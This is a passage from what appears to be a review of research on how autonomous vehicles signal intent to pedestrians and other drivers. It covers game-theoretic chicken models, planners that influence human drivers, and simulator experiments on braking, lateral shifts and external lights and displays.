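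Laws change the payoffs too. If going while a pedestrian waits at a marked crosswalk brings the car an expected penalty of 2 or more, waiting is always the car's better choice. Pedestrians who then step out are using their legal priority, so calling this exploitation is odd. The worry about exploitation fits mid-block crossings better, where cars often have priority. There, a pedestrian would wait even for a car that always yields if the expected penalty for jaywalking were above 2, but few pedestrians face an expected penalty that large because the chance of getting a ticket is small.

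Repeat encounters make Millard-Ball's prediction more likely to come true, because they let people learn. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this with an online game in which each participant's car met a self-driving car at a one-lane bridge 20 times. The car that started closer had the right of way. Participants earned 13 cents per round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took. For 18 of them, the self-driving car was always cautious and backed off the bridge if they drove onto it. About 15% of these participants never took advantage of this, but the others tended to take advantage at every opportunity. One described the car as "completely submissive".

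For another 37 participants, the self-driving car retaliated. If a participant forced it off the bridge, then in the next round it took the bridge first and blocked the way for 18 seconds, which held the participant's pay to about two cents. If the participant then stopped forcing it off, the car stopped retaliating. Most participants stopped bullying it after a few rounds. The car also used its horn to show that it was retaliating, because people in earlier trials had not understood why it was driving so slowly. The experiment therefore partly tests explicit communication, and its design cannot separate the effect of the horn from the effect of the delay. The car also met the same person every time, whereas on a real street it would usually be retaliating against someone other than the pedestrian who had bullied it.

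### Chicken played one step at a time

The basic game gives each side a single choice, so it leaves out the approach, when both have many chances to give way. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox et al., 2018) therefore introduces a model called *sequential chicken*, which splits the game into turns. Two players approach a crossing point, each along a row of squares. On each turn, both move at the same time, either one square (slow) or two (fast). They can see each other's position but cannot swerve or signal. Each player is penalized for delay, and much more heavily for a collision.

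The solution works backward from the end of the game, when somebody has passed or the players have collided and the payoffs are known. One turn earlier, the players face a two-by-two table like the one above, with a possible next position in each cell, and the table's equilibrium gives the value of their current position. Repeating this calculation back to the start gives a value and a probability of slowing down for every position.

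While the car and the person are tied, each one's probability of yielding starts low and climbs toward one half as they get closer. If only one of them slows, the other passes first, but they stay tied if both go slow or both go fast. Near the crossing point, each therefore does best by choosing almost at random. For this reason, Camara and colleagues point out, two polite road users can be nearly as dangerous as two aggressive ones. If each yields with probability 0.1, they stay tied 82% of the time, and at 0.5 they stay tied half the time.

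Fox and colleagues found that some chance of a collision must always remain when position is the only signal of intent, and they suggest other forms of signalling as a way to reduce it. This is a formal argument for displays, but it holds only if people believe them. A pedestrian who knows that the car always stops has no reason to believe a light announcing that it will not.

*Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) presents the model as a solution to the freezing robot problem. The car occasionally refuses to yield, which is enough to make some pedestrians give way. When a collision would harm one side more, as it would a pedestrian, the model has that side yield more often. The one-shot game gives the opposite result in its random equilibrium. There the pedestrian goes 4% of the time and the car only 2%, because each side's probability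 of going depends on what the *other* would lose in a collision. The result depends too much on the form of the model to be a good basis for deciding how often a car should refuse to stop.

Camara and colleagues had 16 people play the game in pairs on a board, with the crossing point ten squares from each player. On every turn, both players secretly chose a card marked 1 or 2, then revealed their cards together. Each pair played three games in which they imagined commuting to work and three for chocolates. In the chocolate games, whoever crossed first won two, the other player won one, and neither won any if they collided. Players collided more often when playing for chocolates. The best fit to the players' choices implied that they cared about saving time and hardly at all about crashing, which reflects the board game more than behavior on real roads. The paper presents the experiment mainly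 as a demonstration of the method.

Eight years later, Soni and Fox (2026) ran the first test with a real automated vehicle. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, 27 people each crossed 20 times in front of a small vehicle that played sequential chicken. It moved at no more than 0.2 m/s, and a passenger on board could cut the power. Participants had to put one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to about a third of their normal pace or less. After each crossing, the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer if the pedestrian had won and further away if they had lost, to produce as many ties as possible.

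The team recorded 572 moments when the vehicle and a pedestrian were on course to collide, and the pedestrian went first in 57% of them. As the model predicts, people rarely yielded 4 m from the meeting point and had almost always done so by the time they reached it. But the best fit set the penalty for a collision at only three seconds of the pedestrian's time, while the vehicle's software assumed 100 seconds. In the one-shot game, a collision penalty of 3 raises the threshold for stepping out from 2% to 50%.

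Three seconds is not a realistic value for a person's life, and the participants knew that the passenger would intervene. The passenger had to stop the vehicle in three crossings, and those participants said they had deliberately tested the passenger. Soni and Fox also suggest that people were avoiding the discomfort of a vehicle coming too close, rather than an injury. The experiment supports the shape of the model's curve, but gives no usable estimate of how people would behave in front of a car at 50 km/h.

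### A planner that counts on a response

Sequential chicken treats the car and the pedestrian as equals who choose at the same time. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) instead models the car as the leader and a human driver as the follower. Solving the full game takes too much computation, and people don't work out equilibria while driving, so the planner assumes that the driver can tell what the car will do over the next few moments and responds in whatever way suits the driver best.

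This makes two optimisations, one inside the other. If u_R is the car's plan, u_H is the driver's, and R_R and R_H are the rewards that each gets, then:

driver's response to u_R = the u_H that maximises R_H(u_R, u_H)

car's plan = the u_R that maximises R_R(u_R, driver's response to u_R)

The team learned R_H from driving recorded in a simulator, using inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the reward that makes the recorded driving most probable. The method assumes that the probability of a motion is proportional to exp(R_H). Dragan and Srinivasa made the same assumption about observers, with negative cost in place of reward. The reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed, staying on the road and keeping away from other cars.

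To improve its plan, the car has to know how a slight change in the plan would change the driver's response. Suppose a driver wants to travel at 30 m/s but also to match the speed r of a car that has just merged ahead, and that the reward for travelling at speed h is −(h − 30)² − 3(h − r)². The best response is h = (30 + 3r)/4. If the car ahead slows from 30 to 26 m/s, the driver slows to 27, or 0.75 m/s for each 1 m/s the car slows. Real problems have no such formula for h, but the slope of the driver's reward R_H is zero at the best response, and differentiating that condition with respect to r gives the same 0.75. Like Brüdigam and colleagues' highway planner, the planner here uses model predictive control, so the car repeats the calculation at every step.

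Some of the planner's behaviour looked like signalling, although nobody had programmed any signals into it. The car merged in front of a driver to make the driver slow down. It straddled two lanes to move a driver into the third. At an intersection, it backed up slightly so that the driver would go first. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), a longer version of the work, describes a car that inches forward at an intersection to see whether it can go.

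Ten licensed drivers tested the planner in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the comparison condition, the car was rewarded only for driving fast and avoiding collisions. In the other condition, it was also rewarded for making the driver either slow down, move left or right, or cross the intersection first. With the extra reward, drivers slowed down (F(1, 160) = 228.54, where a value near 1 would mean no effect), moved in the rewarded direction (F(2, 227) = 55.58), and crossed first significantly more often (χ² = 106.41). The probability of results this strong by chance was below 0.0001 in each case.

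These statistics come from many repeated drives by only ten people, who faced no real risk. The drivers also responded less strongly than the simulated driver in the planner. Sadigh lists further limits, including that the planner handles only one human driver at a time and would not work well against an adversary.

The study measured how drivers acted but not whether they understood the car's intent. Legible motion works by changing an observer's beliefs, but this planner models only how drivers respond. A driver may brake to avoid hitting a car that cuts in without knowing what the car is trying to do. By contrast, backing up at an intersection both shows that the car is giving way and makes more room.

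People may also stop responding as the model expects. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, found that planners of this kind influence people during the first few encounters, before people adapt. For example, a driver who has let a car merge several times may speed up to block it. In a study with 20 people driving a simulated car, and a smaller study with a drone, a planner that tracked how each person's strategy was changing kept its influence better over more than 25 encounters. Sagheb and colleagues also warn that a car that always yields may teach people to drive aggressively around it.

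Cars that respond to people in a familiar way may be easier to deal with than cars that always yield or never do. In *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025) had 50 drivers in virtual reality meet autonomous cars at intersections without traffic lights. Some cars always yielded, some never did, and some decided from moment to moment, using a model trained on encounters between human drivers. The responsive cars caused less stress and hesitation than either of the other kinds. Because they were also the only ones trained on human driving, the benefit could come from their familiar style as much as from their responsiveness.

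### Predictability that people can exploit

Pedestrians are safest when they can predict what a car will do, but they can easily hold up a car that predictably yields. A car that yields at random is harder to hold up, but pedestrians can't tell whether it will stop. Geoffrey Fowler had this problem at his crosswalk. The cars he counted drove on about 70% of the time, far above the 2% threshold, so standing still was the right choice according to the game.

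A car can move predictably, however, without its decision to yield being predictable, and people who push in front of a car are exploiting a predictable decision. A car could leave open whether it will yield during the early part of its approach, then make it obvious once it has decided to stop, so that people are invited to cross only after that decision. The braking would probably have to be very clear. In the earlier example of a car 40 m from a crosswalk, one second of braking at 2 m/s² left a 16% chance that the car would drive on, so a pedestrian with a 2% threshold should still wait. Braking at 4 m/s² left a chance of less than 1%, which is low enough to cross.

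That does nothing to stop people who step out to force the car to yield. A small chance that the car will not stop would deter them in theory, but it is unacceptable in practice. If one pedestrian in 100 steps out without looking, and the car drives on in 2% of encounters regardless, one encounter in 5,000 ends in a collision. A fleet of 1,000 cars with 50 such encounters each per day would hit ten people a day.

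Any workable deterrent therefore has to do less harm than a collision. Camara and colleagues propose sounding the horn or even spraying water. Soni and Fox's results suggest that a slow vehicle coming uncomfortably close may be enough, although on a road this would mean driving at people. The 18-second delay in the bridge game is the mildest of these penalties, but it also delays the car's own passengers.

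## Simulator experiments on braking, speed and position

Pedestrians have to judge whether an approaching car is slowing down from a small, growing image of it, though the equations for legible motion and the game-of-chicken models assume that they can see what the car is doing. Researchers study how well people make this judgment by varying the motion of a simulated car. The car has an empty driver's seat and no eHMI, so if people respond differently to two approaches, the motion is the likely reason.

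### How the experiments work

The simplest set-up is a video on an ordinary screen, which lets a team recruit more than a thousand people online for a few hundred dollars. In virtual reality, participants wear a headset and can turn to look down the road. In a projection room, participants walk across a street projected onto the walls and floor.

The share of people who cross shows how often they accepted the gap in front of the car. The moment they step out, or the car's distance at that moment, shows how soon they felt sure. Some teams cut the approach short and ask whether the car was going to stop, which tests people's judgement directly. Others track people's confidence through the whole approach by having them hold down a key for as long as crossing feels safe, as De Clercq and colleagues did when studying displays. Researchers can also compute *surrogate safety measures*, which express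 how close an encounter came to a collision.

Most experimenters include some cars that don't stop, so that participants have a reason to watch. But in *Uncertainty on Display* (2025), a virtual-reality experiment on whether a car should show how confident it is, the car always braked from 35 m away and yielded. Participants in a design like that can learn that stepping out is safe regardless of how the car moves.

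### Braking early or late

Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues (2023), in *Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians' crossing decisions*, put 30 adults in a projection room at the University of Leeds with a 9 m by 4 m walking area. A driverless sedan approached along a single lane at 25, 40 or 55 km/h. It came into view when it was 3 or 6 seconds away at that speed.

In a third of the trials, the car held its speed and drove past. In another third, it braked from the start and stopped 2.5 m from the participant. In the rest, it held its speed for a while and then braked harder to stop in the same place. From 55 km/h and 6 seconds away, for example, the car decelerated at 1.31 m/s² when it braked early and 3.14 m/s² when it braked late. Each participant went through 36 of these approaches and crossed or let the car pass. The same people then watched 72 clips that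 ended at one of four points in the approach, and said whether the car was stopping or passing.

Everyone eventually crossed in front of the cars that yielded, so whether a car braked early or late affected only when people crossed. With a 6-second gap, the crossings fell into two clusters. Many people left the curb almost as soon as the car appeared, before they could have learned much from its braking. Most of the others waited until the car had stopped or was about to stop.

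Braking made no significant difference to whether people in the first cluster crossed immediately. At 40 km/h, they did so in 43 of the 60 trials with early braking, against 33 with late braking and 36 with no braking. These participants were judging the gap. They also crossed more often when the car was faster, because a car 6 seconds away at 55 km/h is more than twice as far off as one at 25 km/h. This is a known weakness in how people judge traffic. Sripada, Bazilinskyy and de Winter (2021), in *Automated vehicles that communicate implicitly*, describe an experiment by Petzoldt in which people accepted shorter time gaps in front of cars at 50 km/h than at 30 km/h, apparently because they misjudged how long the faster cars would take to arrive.

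Braking did affect the people who waited. More of them crossed before the car had stopped if it had braked early, while late braking tended to keep them on the curb until it stopped. Participants watching the clips also recognised a yielding car more reliably when it had braked early. But the late braking was also harder in every comparison, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of timing from that of force. It also did not include braking that is both early and harder than necessary, which the legibility formula favours.

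The early braking that Tian and colleagues tested is close to what a considerate human driver does, so their result mostly supports ordinary smooth driving. *How Should Automated Vehicles Approach Pedestrians?* also supports it, because participants rated early, gentle braking as safer and closer to what they expected than late, hard braking. Whether they could see a driver mattered less.

### How braking looks from the curb

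Tian and colleagues measured how visible the braking was using a quantity that goes back to a 1976 paper by the psychologist David Lee. As a car approaches, its image on the eye widens. Tau (τ) is the width of the image divided by the rate at which it is widening, and it roughly equals the time until the car arrives if it keeps its present speed. A person could in principle perceive tau without knowing the car's distance or speed. Tau-dot (τ̇) is the rate at which tau changes.

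When a car holds its speed, each passing second brings its arrival one second closer, so τ̇ is −1. Braking slows this countdown. If Z is the car's distance, v its speed and D its braking rate, then

τ̇ = Z × D / v² − 1

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate D needs v² / 2D metres to stop. It can stop within Z, its distance from the pedestrian, only if Z × D / v² is at least one half. This means that τ̇, the rate of change of the car's time to arrival (Z / v), must be at least −0.5. In principle, then, a pedestrian could tell whether a car is braking hard enough from how quickly its time to arrival is falling.

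In the earlier example, a car is 40 m away and moving at 10 m/s. If it brakes at 1.25 m/s², the ordinary rate for stopping at the line, τ̇ is 40 × 1.25 / 100 − 1 = −0.5. This comfortable stop is therefore on the border between stopping and not stopping, which fits with the legibility formula's moderate 0.65. At 2 m/s², τ̇ is −0.2, and at 4 m/s² it is +0.6.

The same equation implies that a car gains by stopping well short of the pedestrian. If it brakes steadily to stop s metres short, its τ̇ at distance Z is Z / (2(Z − s)) − 1. At 20 m away, a car that will stop 2.5 m short has a τ̇ of −0.43, and one that will stop 8 m short has a τ̇ of −0.17. Stopping 5.5 m farther back would raise the example car's braking only from 1.33 to 1.56 m/s². Tian and colleagues always stopped the car at 2.5 m, so their experiment did not test this prediction.

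As τ̇ rose, more of Tian and colleagues' participants judged that the car was stopping. But when two cars had nearly the same τ̇, participants judged the one that had been braking longer more accurately. The researchers suggest that pedestrians add up evidence over time rather than react to the value at a single instant. That would explain why braking hard and briefly late in the approach does not make up for a late start. They also warn against treating τ̇ as *the* cue that people use. Psychologists dispute the role of tau, and the study did not analyse how it affected the decision to cross.

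People may also fail to notice gentle braking from far away. If the example car is 1.8 m wide, its image grows to 3.44 degrees after a second at constant speed. If it instead brakes at 2 m/s² for that second, its image grows to 3.33 degrees and is then widening about a quarter more slowly. In a study by Schmidt and colleagues, described by Sripada and colleagues, pedestrians had to decide as soon as possible whether to cross. Most recognised correctly whether a car was braking when it was close and travelling at 15 km/h, but not when it was farther away and travelling at 40 km/h. Braking very early may therefore give pedestrians more time to gather evidence, but little evidence at first.

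### Slow cars that drive on

Tian and colleagues' most worrying result is that participants tended to think a slow car was stopping, whether or not it was. When a car approached at a steady 25 km/h from 6 seconds away, nearly 90% said after the first clip that it was giving way. From 3 seconds away, 65% said so, although by the end of that one-second clip the car was 14 m away and two seconds from reaching them. The error was less common in the longer clips.

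People can reasonably infer that a slow car is yielding when a human is driving it. Someone doing 25 km/h on a street where others do 40 has often already begun to yield. Under the legibility formula, a driver who meant to go through would have no reason to drive that slowly. An automated car might do so anyway, because its software slows down whenever its estimate of what is ahead is uncertain.

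Participants were more cautious in the crossing task than their answers about the clips suggested. Hardly anyone stepped in front of a car that was 3 seconds away and holding its speed, even the slow car whose intent 65% of them had misjudged in the clips. Misjudging a car's intent is less dangerous when the gap is too short for people to risk crossing. With a longer gap, people cross anyway, and the mistake does no harm if they have time to finish. The risk probably lies in between, where pedestrians rely on the car slowing further to finish crossing safely.

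Tian and colleagues advise developers to make cars brake early and avoid long, low-speed approaches, and suggest an explicit yielding signal for ambiguous cases. This counts against the compromise in Lanzetti and colleagues' model, because a waiting family might well take the car's slowing as an invitation to cross.

### Firmer braking and a dipping nose

Some evidence suggests that exaggerated braking helps. Ackermann and colleagues found that pedestrians noticed braking sooner when it was stronger, according to *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians* (2022).

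Dietrich and colleagues tested braking together with pitch, the dip of a car's nose as it slows. Thirty people in virtual reality waited at the roadside while a car approached. Sripada and colleagues describe the three approaches as constant braking (the baseline), hard early braking ("defensive") and hard late braking ("aggressive"). The car's nose either stayed level, dipped in proportion to the braking, dipped more than that, or dipped before the braking began. A level nose is unnatural for a braking car, and the exaggerated and early dips amount to deliberate signals that a car with active suspension could produce.

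People started to cross sooner when the car braked defensively. An early or exaggerated dip of the nose had more effect with that braking than without it. But participants generally disliked all three artificial versions of the pitch and said they expected the nose to dip in proportion to the braking. They seem to have treated pitch as a by-product of braking, so a mismatched dip looked wrong to them. The experiment therefore supports exaggerated braking but gives little reason to exaggerate the pitch too.

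Three braking patterns are too few to show whether a braking car has a limit like the one Dragan and Srinivasa found for their moving point, or where that limit is. Tian and colleagues mention earlier work in which late, harsh braking made pedestrians back away, so firm braking can at least frighten people when the car is already close.

### Moving sideways in the lane

Sideways movement is much easier to see from the front than braking. If the car in the example also moved a metre to one side during its first second, its image would shift by almost 2 degrees, whereas braking reduces its width by only a tenth of a degree.

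Sripada and colleagues tested whether people can interpret a car's sideways movement as a signal of whether it will yield. Participants watched online animations in which a small car with an empty driver's seat approached at about 40 km/h in a lane 5 m wide. In half the clips, the car braked at 2.74 m/s² from 30 m away and stopped 8.5 m short. It either stayed in the centre of the lane or drifted 0.4, 0.8 or 1.2 m to one side, starting at the braking point or 20 m before it. For half the participants, a drift toward them meant the car would yield and a drift away meant it would not. For the other half, the meanings were reversed.

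Participants were more likely to feel safe crossing when a yielding car moved toward the pedestrian than when it moved away or stayed in the centre, and larger shifts had a stronger effect. Sripada and colleagues looked at one second in which the car was braking but had not stopped. In the best case, a 1.2 m shift that started early and came with a turn signal, 42% of participants were holding down the key that meant crossing felt safe. The shifts made little difference for cars that didn't yield. The trend for yielding cars was the same among participants from Venezuela, the United States and India. Drivers may already use their position in the lane to signal intent. When another team asked drivers to show through their driving that they would not stop, most moved half a metre away from the pedestrian.

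In an unplanned finding, participants rated the turn signal as an intuitive sign that the car would yield, although it carried no information about yielding in the experiment. Like low speed, a turn signal suggests that the car is about to pull over.

The researchers told half the participants beforehand that the car's sideways movement would show whether it intended to stop, but not which direction meant what. This hardly helped. Among those who saw the car move toward them to yield, 38% of the informed and 36% of the uninformed held the key during the crucial second. When the researchers asked everyone afterward why the car had moved sideways, about 34% explained it correctly and another 9% were partly right. These figures may overstate how well people understood the movement, because participants had answered a question after every clip about how well the car's behaviour signalled its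 intent. In a pilot study with 630 people and no such question, only 7% understood, and 23% thought the car was reacting to a pedestrian.

The cue therefore had a weak effect on participants, most of whom did not know it was a cue. Sripada and colleagues conclude that pedestrians would need training, but they did not test whether training helps, since even the informed group had to guess what the cue meant. People got used to whichever version they had seen. More than 80% of those who had seen the car move toward them to yield preferred that version, while those who had seen the reverse were split about evenly.

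The clips also showed a pedestrian only on the near side of the road. Someone waiting on the opposite curb would see the same car moving away, which by this code means it will not stop. Nikolaidis and colleagues' robot arms had the same problem when people watched from different places.

### Oncoming drivers at a narrow gap

At a road bottleneck, where parked vehicles on both sides leave room for only one car, a driver and an automated car may arrive from opposite directions at the same time. In Germany, where much of this research took place, the law gives neither priority. Because the cars approach each other almost head on, it is hard to see from one car that the other is slowing down.

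Rettenmaier, Dinkel and Bengler (2021), in *Communication via motion*, had 34 people drive toward such a bottleneck in a simulator. The automated car held its speed, braked in one step or braked in two steps, and it drove straight or moved sideways by a smaller or larger amount, for nine combinations in all. When it moved sideways, the human drivers got through faster, crashed less often and rated the car's communication higher.

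*The Matter of How and When* (Rettenmaier and Bengler, 2021), a follow-up with 31 drivers, compared a one-metre sideways shift, an eHMI, and both together. Even without the display, the shift worked better than speed changes alone. Drivers understood the car's intention more easily, and none crashed when it moved toward the edge to yield or toward the centre to insist on going first, while a few crashed when it kept its line. The drawback is that the car needs several metres to build up the shift, and drivers took correspondingly longer to decide.

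*Investigating driver responses to automated vehicles in a bottleneck scenario* (2025) confirms much of this with 40 drivers. The sideways shift influenced them most. When a yielding car moved away from the centre line, drivers went first more often, decided sooner and felt safer. They responded no differently when they believed a person was driving the other car, which suggests that they interpreted an automated car's motion as they would any driver's.

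Exaggerated movement was useful when the car was giving way, but when it was not going to yield, drivers gave way more often and decided faster if it simply held its line. Moving toward the centre made its intention easier to understand but didn't change how safe drivers felt.

Of the exaggerated cues in these experiments, the sideways shift at a bottleneck has the best support. Drivers could use it from the first encounter without explanation, probably because it was already familiar. Rettenmaier and Bengler point out that human drivers already move over to let others through. Practice also helped, as drivers got faster from one encounter to the next. Pedestrians have less experience interpreting a car's drift toward the curb.

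A cue that people act on quickly is also dangerous if the car then changes its plan. In the study of nine movements, Rettenmaier, Dinkel and Bengler staged a failure in which the automated car changed its manoeuvre after the driver had begun to respond, and about 97% of the drivers crashed into it.

### What a screen leaves out

Simulated cars usually don't respond to the person in front of them. The automated car at the bottleneck followed its script whatever the driver did, and Rettenmaier and Bengler attribute the few crashes in ordinary encounters to this. They use their crash counts to judge how well drivers understood the car, not to predict accidents.

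Fuest, Schmidt and Bengler (2020), in *Comparison of Methods to Evaluate the Influence of an Automated Vehicle's Driving*, checked how far results carry over from one study method to another. They showed people the same four driving styles in a real car with a hidden driver (34 people), in virtual reality (37) and on video (46). The car either let the pedestrian go first or went first, and did so either clearly or ambiguously. The table gives the share of responses that misread the car's intention.

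| What the car did | Real car | Virtual reality | Video of the real car | Video of the virtual car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yielded, clear driving | 0% | 3% | 11% | 4% |
| Yielded, ambiguous driving | 77% | 30% | 62% | 64% |
| Went first, clear driving | 3% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Went first, ambiguous driving | 71% | 41% | 32% | 28% |

With every method, most people read the clear driving correctly and made far more mistakes with the ambiguous driving. A simulator can therefore show which of two very different styles is easier to understand, but it doesn't reliably predict how often people will be wrong. Ambiguous yielding misled 77% of people with the real car and 30% in virtual reality. People also recognised clear yielding more slowly on video, after 5.3 to 5.6 seconds, than with the real car, after 4.1 seconds. Part of the gap may be due to age, because the real-car group was on average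 more than ten years older than the others.

When the virtual-reality group pressed a button on recognising the car's intention, 30% misread the ambiguous car that yielded and 41% misread the ambiguous car that went first. When the same people walked across the virtual road, the errors fell to 3% and 5%, presumably because people who have to walk wait until they are sure. Tian and colleagues' participants were also more cautious when they had to cross than when they only had to answer. Qi and Menozzi (2023), in *Investigating pedestrian crossing decision with autonomous cars in virtual reality*, point out that most field studies with automated vehicles don't let people cross either, for safety reasons, so using a real car does not by itself solve the problem.

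Even participants who physically walk in a simulator are in no danger of being hit. Some people in Kaleefathullah and colleagues' experiment walked into the virtual car, and we don't know how many of them would have hesitated in front of a real one. The lack of danger should matter least for comparisons within one experiment, such as early versus late braking, and most for absolute numbers, such as the size of the gap that people accept.

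Most of these experiments also show one car on a straight road. Harkin, in *Interaction at Intersections*, notes that the evidence on implicit communication comes largely from simple manoeuvres. *What to rely on* (2023), a video experiment with turning vehicles, found that driving dynamics and distance still had the most influence on whether people would cross. Vehicle size also matters, since people in the 2022 online study were less willing to cross in front of an automated bus than in front of a small automated car.

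Results can differ between cities. *Assessment of Latent Pedestrian–Vehicle Interaction Risk Profiles at Midblock Crossing in VR* (Al-Haideri, Farooq and Cherchi, 2026) used surrogate safety measures to sort virtual-reality sessions from Toronto and Newcastle into profiles ranging from risk-accepting to highly cautious. Sessions with only automated cars differed significantly from sessions with only human-driven cars in Newcastle, but not in Toronto. Tian and colleagues recruited only people who had lived in Britain within the previous year, reasoning that experience of local traffic shapes how people cross. Their figures for who crosses, and when, may not hold for San Francisco.

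## Simulator experiments on lights, displays and sounds

To someone on the curb, a car that has just begun to brake looks almost the same as one that has not. A lamp that comes on with the brakes is much easier to notice, and over the past decade testing such signals has become a research field. For their 2026 review, Tran and colleagues searched four databases and the reference lists of earlier reviews, and collected 620 publications on external human-machine interfaces (eHMIs). Almost none were published before 2017, and 90 to 100 appeared each year from 2019 to 2024.

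### What the 620 publications cover

Most of this work is about pedestrians and passenger cars. Tran and colleagues counted 424 papers on pedestrians, 73 on drivers and 51 on cyclists. Passenger cars appear in 407 papers, and trucks, vans, delivery robots and cargo bikes in 28. Lights are the most common design (163 papers), followed by displays (153), eyes, faces and other human-like features (47), sounds (44) and images projected on the road (37). Only 14 papers cover malfunctions, misleading signals or overtrust, and 13 cover what happens as people get used to a signal. The counts are approximate because one person coded the papers, using only titles and abstracts for several of the categories.

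Tran and colleagues compared the 55 reviews in the collection. The reviews agree that a driverless car has to communicate with pedestrians somehow, that its messages should be easy to understand, and that they should describe what the car is doing and leave the decision to the pedestrian. The first point doesn't necessarily require a display, because a car already communicates by braking. The reviews disagree on whether it needs anything more.

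Some experiments find that people prefer signals that give advice to signals that describe the car's state, and others find no difference. Poor weather and poor light make visual signals hard to see, traffic noise drowns out sounds, and vibration reaches only people who carry a suitable device. Few experiments compare lights, text and sound directly, and those that do are small.

The usual way to settle such disagreements is a meta-analysis, which pools many experiments into one estimate. Tran and colleagues decided against one because researchers give the same name to different measurements, work in settings that range from headsets to public roads, and in many cases don't report the size of the effects they found. Three teams, for example, measure the time a pedestrian takes to start crossing in three different ways. A team at Leeds counts it from when a gap opens in the traffic, a team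 in Birmingham counts it from when the car begins to slow, and a third team times a button press by people who stand still. An average of the three would mean very little, so the experiments have to be read one at a time.

### A familiar signal and a new one

For *Learning to interpret novel eHMI* (2022), Lee, Madigan and colleagues used the Leeds projection room where a later study compared early and late braking. Forty people each completed 144 trials. Two cars approached from the right at 25, 30 or 35 mph, the second between 2 and 5 seconds behind the first, and participants crossed between them if they felt comfortable. In half the trials, the second car kept its speed. In the other half, it braked from 38.5 m away and stopped 2.5 m short. Half of the braking cars also gave a signal, so the team could compare the same braking with and without it.

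The signal was a slowly pulsing cyan band of light around the windscreen for one group of 20 participants and a flash of the headlights for the other 20. British drivers often flash their headlights to let people go first, although the Highway Code tells them to do so only to make their presence known. Nobody explained either signal to the participants.

People set off 1.1 seconds earlier when the headlights flashed than when a braking car gave no signal, and 0.2 seconds earlier when the band pulsed. The difference with the headlights fell from about 1.4 seconds in the first of three blocks of trials to about 0.9 seconds in each of the other two, as people became quicker to cross in front of braking cars that gave no signal. The difference with the band was almost zero in the first block and about a quarter of a second after that.

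Visibility accounts for some of the difference. When participants pressed a button as soon as they saw the signal, they noticed the headlights from 31 m away and the band from 28 m. But the cars covered those 3 m in about 0.3 seconds, so most of the headlights' advantage probably came from familiarity. A projector can't reproduce the brightness of real headlights, so these distances would differ on a road.

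The headlights helped most when the second car was slow and close behind the first. When it was going 25 mph and was 2 seconds behind, participants in the first block waited an average of 3.8 seconds without the headlight flash and 1.3 seconds with it. With a 5-second gap, neither signal made a reliable difference. At 35 mph, a car 5 seconds away is 78 m off and will not light its signal for another 2.5 seconds, by which time many people have already left the curb.

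Participants' ratings of how safe each crossing had felt hardly changed. On a four-point scale, the average was 3.36 without the flashing headlights and 3.38 with them, and 3.30 without the band and 3.44 with it. Participants who saw the headlights flash set off a second earlier but did not feel noticeably safer.

### What a signal adds to clear braking

A car can also brake for reasons unrelated to the pedestrian. Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024), in *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, put 30 people in headsets on a virtual street where cars were queued at a red light 34 m past the crossing point. The second approaching car was travelling at 30 mph when it began to brake 40 m from the pedestrian. In most trials, it braked at 2.43 m/s² and stopped 3 m short of the pedestrian. In the rest, it braked at 1.52 m/s², drove past and joined the queue.

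Many people crossed as soon as the gap opened, and many others waited until the car had almost stopped. The crossings in between, when the car was 6 to 39 m away, show best how people read its intent. Without any signal, people made such a crossing in 21% of the trials in which the car was yielding and 11% of those in which it was braking to join the queue, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. The light band left the figure for yielding cars at 21%. Flashing headlights raised it to 34%, but they also flashed on cars that were only joining the queue, which led more people to cross in front of those cars too.

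In both Leeds experiments, participants eventually crossed in front of every car that yielded, with or without a correct signal. A correct signal led them to cross sooner, which shortens the pedestrian's wait and improves traffic flow. Neither experiment gives any reason to think that a correct signal made crossing in front of a yielding car safer.

The experiments also leave open how much a signal adds when the car's braking is very clear. A car can stop in time only if τ̇, the rate at which its time to arrival changes, is at least −0.5. Every braking car in the 2022 experiment started at −0.47. In the 2024 experiment, the yielding car started at −0.46 and the car that joined the queue started at −0.66. All the yielding cars were therefore braking about as gently as they could. Firmer braking would be easier to see, so a signal would add less. According to the legibility formula, an observer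 who has watched one second of braking at 4 m/s² is 99% sure that the car will stop, so a light that comes on with the brakes could save that observer about a second at most.

Real pedestrians wait much longer than that. In the 2024 experiment, 35% of the crossings in front of yielding cars that gave no signal began only when the car had stopped or nearly stopped. If these people trusted a signal, it could save them several seconds, perhaps even when the car brakes firmly. We don't know how many would still wait if the car braked firmly, because neither experiment included a car that did.

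For *The Interaction Effects of Autonomous Vehicle Deceleration Style and eHMI Presence*, Tian, Luo and Tan showed 23 people simulated videos of a car that slowed in one of three styles, with or without a text display. Participants swiped up or down on a tablet to report how willing they were to cross. More aggressive braking made people less willing, and the text partly offset this. The text had the most effect when the car's behaviour left its intent unclear. Answers given while watching a video are weaker evidence than behaviour on a real road. If the pattern holds, though, a display helps most on cars that brake badly, and a company that can add a display to such a car can also improve its braking.

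A front brake light is a more modest addition. It shows only that the brakes are on, which is what pedestrians find hardest to see from straight ahead. *Directional Light-based External Human-Machine Interface with Onboarding* (2026) cites research that links front brake lights to a greater feeling of safety, and simulations suggesting that they might prevent certain crashes at intersections. The software doesn't have to judge who is going first, so the light can't mistakenly signal that the car will yield. But on the street with the red light, it would have lit up on both cars, and the pedestrian would still have had to work out which one was going to stop short.

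### Words, symbols and speech

People who are deaf or hard of hearing depend more than others on what they can see, and they often seek eye contact with drivers before they cross. *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues, 2026) began with two focus groups, with six deaf or hard-of-hearing people and six specialists in total. Participants watched videos of six designs and ranked a plain light bar first, closely followed by text and a symbol, while a smile on the bumper came fifth. They did not want the car to give advice about crossing, and one said that "the choice has to be down to the pedestrian".

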